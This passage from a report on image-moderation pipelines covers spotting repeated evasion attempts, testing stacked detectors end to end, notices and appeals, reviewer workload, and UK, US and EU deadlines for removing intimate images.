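**Repeated submission.** An attacker who has to learn from a detector's answers will submit many versions of the same image, as the simulated attackers did in the D4 experiment. A service can compare perceptual hashes of rejected uploads to find near copies. The evidence for this method is indirect, and the method would miss an attacker who prepares the image on other models or spreads the attempts over many accounts. The service also has to store hashes of rejected images, including private photographs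 it rejected by mistake, so it should delete the hashes soon.

Offenders also move between services, while each service mostly monitors only itself, according to founders interviewed by Business Standard. Shared hash databases help with images that somebody has already identified. Sharing account or payment data between companies would reveal more, but if one company wrongly flagged someone, the others could act on the same mistake.

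### A testing routine

Separate scores for each stage aren't enough to work out the pipeline's score, because they don't show how often two detectors miss the same image or, in a staged pipeline, which images each stage receives. Suppose a later stage catches 950 of 1,000 violating test images when it runs on all of them, but the first stage forwards only 850. The later stage then catches between 800 and 850, depending on how many of the 50 it would miss are among those 850. Separate scores also don't reflect faults between stages. If a detector times out and the software treats the missing score as zero, the pipeline may publish an image that every model would have flagged.

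The operator should therefore run test images through the complete production system, and through each stage separately. For each image it should record every score, the thresholds in force and the final decision. This record shows each stage's miss rate and false-alarm rate, and also two things that separate tests can't:

- the violating images that only one stage caught, which would get through if someone fooled that stage
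- the violating images that every stage missed, which people should examine for something in common.

A test may find few joint misses only because it was small. Even if none of 300 violating images gets past every stage, the true joint miss rate could still be about 1%.

The operator should repeat the test after any change to a model, a threshold or the wording of a policy, and compare the results image by image. An old and a new version might each miss 50 out of 1,000 images, but 30 of those the new version misses could be images the old version caught. Vendors don't always announce updates, so the operator should also run the test on a schedule.

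Some of the test images should be hidden from both the vendor and the staff who tune the pipeline, because accuracy on familiar examples may not carry over to new ones. Willner's company took about an hour to build a labeller for requests to undress or sexualise real people, using examples from the social network X. It did well on those examples, but he had not tried it on a second set and expected it to be less accurate there. He also complains that most public benchmarks don't disclose the instructions given to their labellers, so an operator should store its written rules with its labels.

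Images from recent reviewer decisions, successful appeals and random samples can replace older ones in the test set as uploads change. The set should include images that authorised testers have altered to evade the whole pipeline, since testing one detector at a time made the combined defences of 2017 look stronger than they were. Few people should have access to the results, because an evader could use a list of images that every stage misses.

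Testing for child sexual abuse material needs a different arrangement because an ordinary operator can't lawfully keep a test set of it. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers create legal defences for authorised testers, but only when they are testing whether technology can create prohibited material. That covers image generators but doesn't mention detectors.

### Notices and appeals

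The operator's figure for W can understate the harm of a wrongful block. Someone whose post about breast cancer is blocked during October's awareness month gains little from an appeal decided in December. Artists and sex educators risk repeated blocks, because much of their ordinary work resembles what explicit-content classifiers are built to detect. If each post has a 10% chance of a wrongful block and the blocks are independent, an educator who posts 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one, and some educators will stop posting. The operator can set a higher W for health, art and education, but it then needs a reliable way to recognise such posts, or evaders will label their own posts the same way.

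Notices and appeals limit the harm from mistaken restrictions. Article 17 of the DSA requires services that host users' content to give reasons for a restriction, including whether they used automated means, with an exception for deceptive high-volume commercial content. A service can therefore explain a decision to the person behind a cancer-awareness post without having to do the same for a spam campaign. A useful notice identifies the rule and the part of the post that triggered the decision. It doesn't need to include the score or the threshold, which would help someone trying to score just below the threshold.

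Article 20 requires online platforms, except small ones, to accept complaints for at least six months after a decision, and forbids them from deciding those complaints by automated means alone. The extra work is often manageable. If a pipeline wrongly blocks 1,000 images a day and 5% of the uploaders appeal, the 50 cases take 1% of the reviewers' time in the earlier example. The operator should also review a sample of blocked images that nobody appealed, because people who don't know the system or are embarrassed by the accusation may not complain.

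The stakes are higher when a flag can lead to someone losing their account. Ofcom's new recommendations include sanctions for UK users who share illegal content and bans for child abuse content. A person should confirm such flags before the service acts on them, particularly when they come from a classifier for previously unknown images, because no one has reviewed those images before.

### What reviewers have to look at

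Putting the riskiest images first also means that reviewers see more disturbing ones. Suppose 25 people share the 5,000 daily reviews in the earlier example. Each sees about 52 violating images a day if the highest-risk images come first, and 14 if the operator ranks by risk and reach. An operator that changes the order should also adjust the workload, for example by shortening shifts on the worst categories.

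When an upload matches a hash of known illegal material, a service can remove it without anyone viewing it, as Society for Computers & Law points out. Grouping near copies lets one decision cover all of them, which would have spared reviewers most of the images from the large Chinese campaign. But a wrong decision also applies to every copy, and a perceptual hash sometimes matches an unrelated picture, so the operator should still check a few matches.

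For the rest, the review screen can first show a small, blurred or black-and-white version, along with the extracted text and the reason for the flag. Reviewers can then settle the easy cases without opening the full picture. They still need to be able to open it, because a blurred thumbnail may hide a deliberate alteration. They should also have regular counselling and the right to move to other work.

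### Legal duties and removal deadlines

The UK and the US now both set a 48-hour limit for removing intimate images shared without consent. They differ on altered copies.

Section 100 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, adds a duty to the Online Safety Act for services where users share content, and a similar one for search engines. They must have proportionate systems designed to take down a reported intimate image as soon as reasonably practicable, and within 48 hours of the report. The same deadline applies to any other content the provider identifies as "the same, or substantially the same". The duty doesn't apply if the provider considers that the image is not an intimate image shared without consent, or that the report did not come from the person shown or someone acting for them.

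In the US, the Take It Down Act requires a platform to remove a reported image and "known identical copies" within 48 hours of a valid request. The country's consumer protection agency, the FTC (2026), has enforced this requirement since 19 May 2026. A platform that removes only exact copies may comply and still leave slightly altered ones online. A British provider that has identified an altered copy would have to remove it if it is substantially the same as the reported image. An operator that serves both countries would do best to search for near copies everywhere, using perceptual hashes and a human check on doubtful matches.

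The US Take It Down Act covers most websites and apps that provide a forum for users' content, and the civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) says the removal process must be clear and conspicuous, and suggests numbering each request and sending status updates. The National Law Review reports that the FTC also urges platforms to accept requests from people without accounts.

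Because of these deadlines, reported intimate images need their own queue, ordered by the time left. In a queue ranked by reach, an image in group A, with 50 expected views, could wait indefinitely.

In late November 2026, Ofcom (2026) began consulting on how British services should meet the new duty. Its proposals include reporting routes that are easy to find and use, and a faster complaints process for people who have reported an intimate image. Under the Act, only they can use the faster process, so an uploader who thinks a removal was wrong has to use the ordinary one. The consultation closes on 20 January 2027.

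Separate British measures aim to detect images before anyone complains. On 18 May 2026, Ofcom decided to recommend that certain services use hash matching for intimate images. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Recent Developments Put Online Service Providers In The Firing Line* (2026) says the change took effect by 30 September, and that a service without hash matching must show that it uses other equally effective means. By November, Ofcom had opened two investigations and was writing to more than 1,000 services. The government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* says ministers must also designate a registry that gives services information about such images.

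DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) lists the next set of drafts, which include a new code on technology for finding unknown content. These drafts recommend classifiers to detect new child abuse images and are not yet in force. Murray explains that Parliament has 40 days to object and the measures take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues them. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on detecting a wider range of harms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm, argues that privacy, free speech and proportionality have become less prominent in this debate.

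The EU's Digital Services Act sets no limit in hours for removing a reported image. Article 16 requires services to decide on reports in a timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner, and Article 8 rules out any general obligation to monitor what users store or share. The largest platforms must still assess and reduce systemic risks, which may include changing how they moderate. Section 2258A of Title 18 of the US Code likewise doesn't require providers to search for child sexual abuse material, but it does require them to report apparent material of this kind once they know about it.
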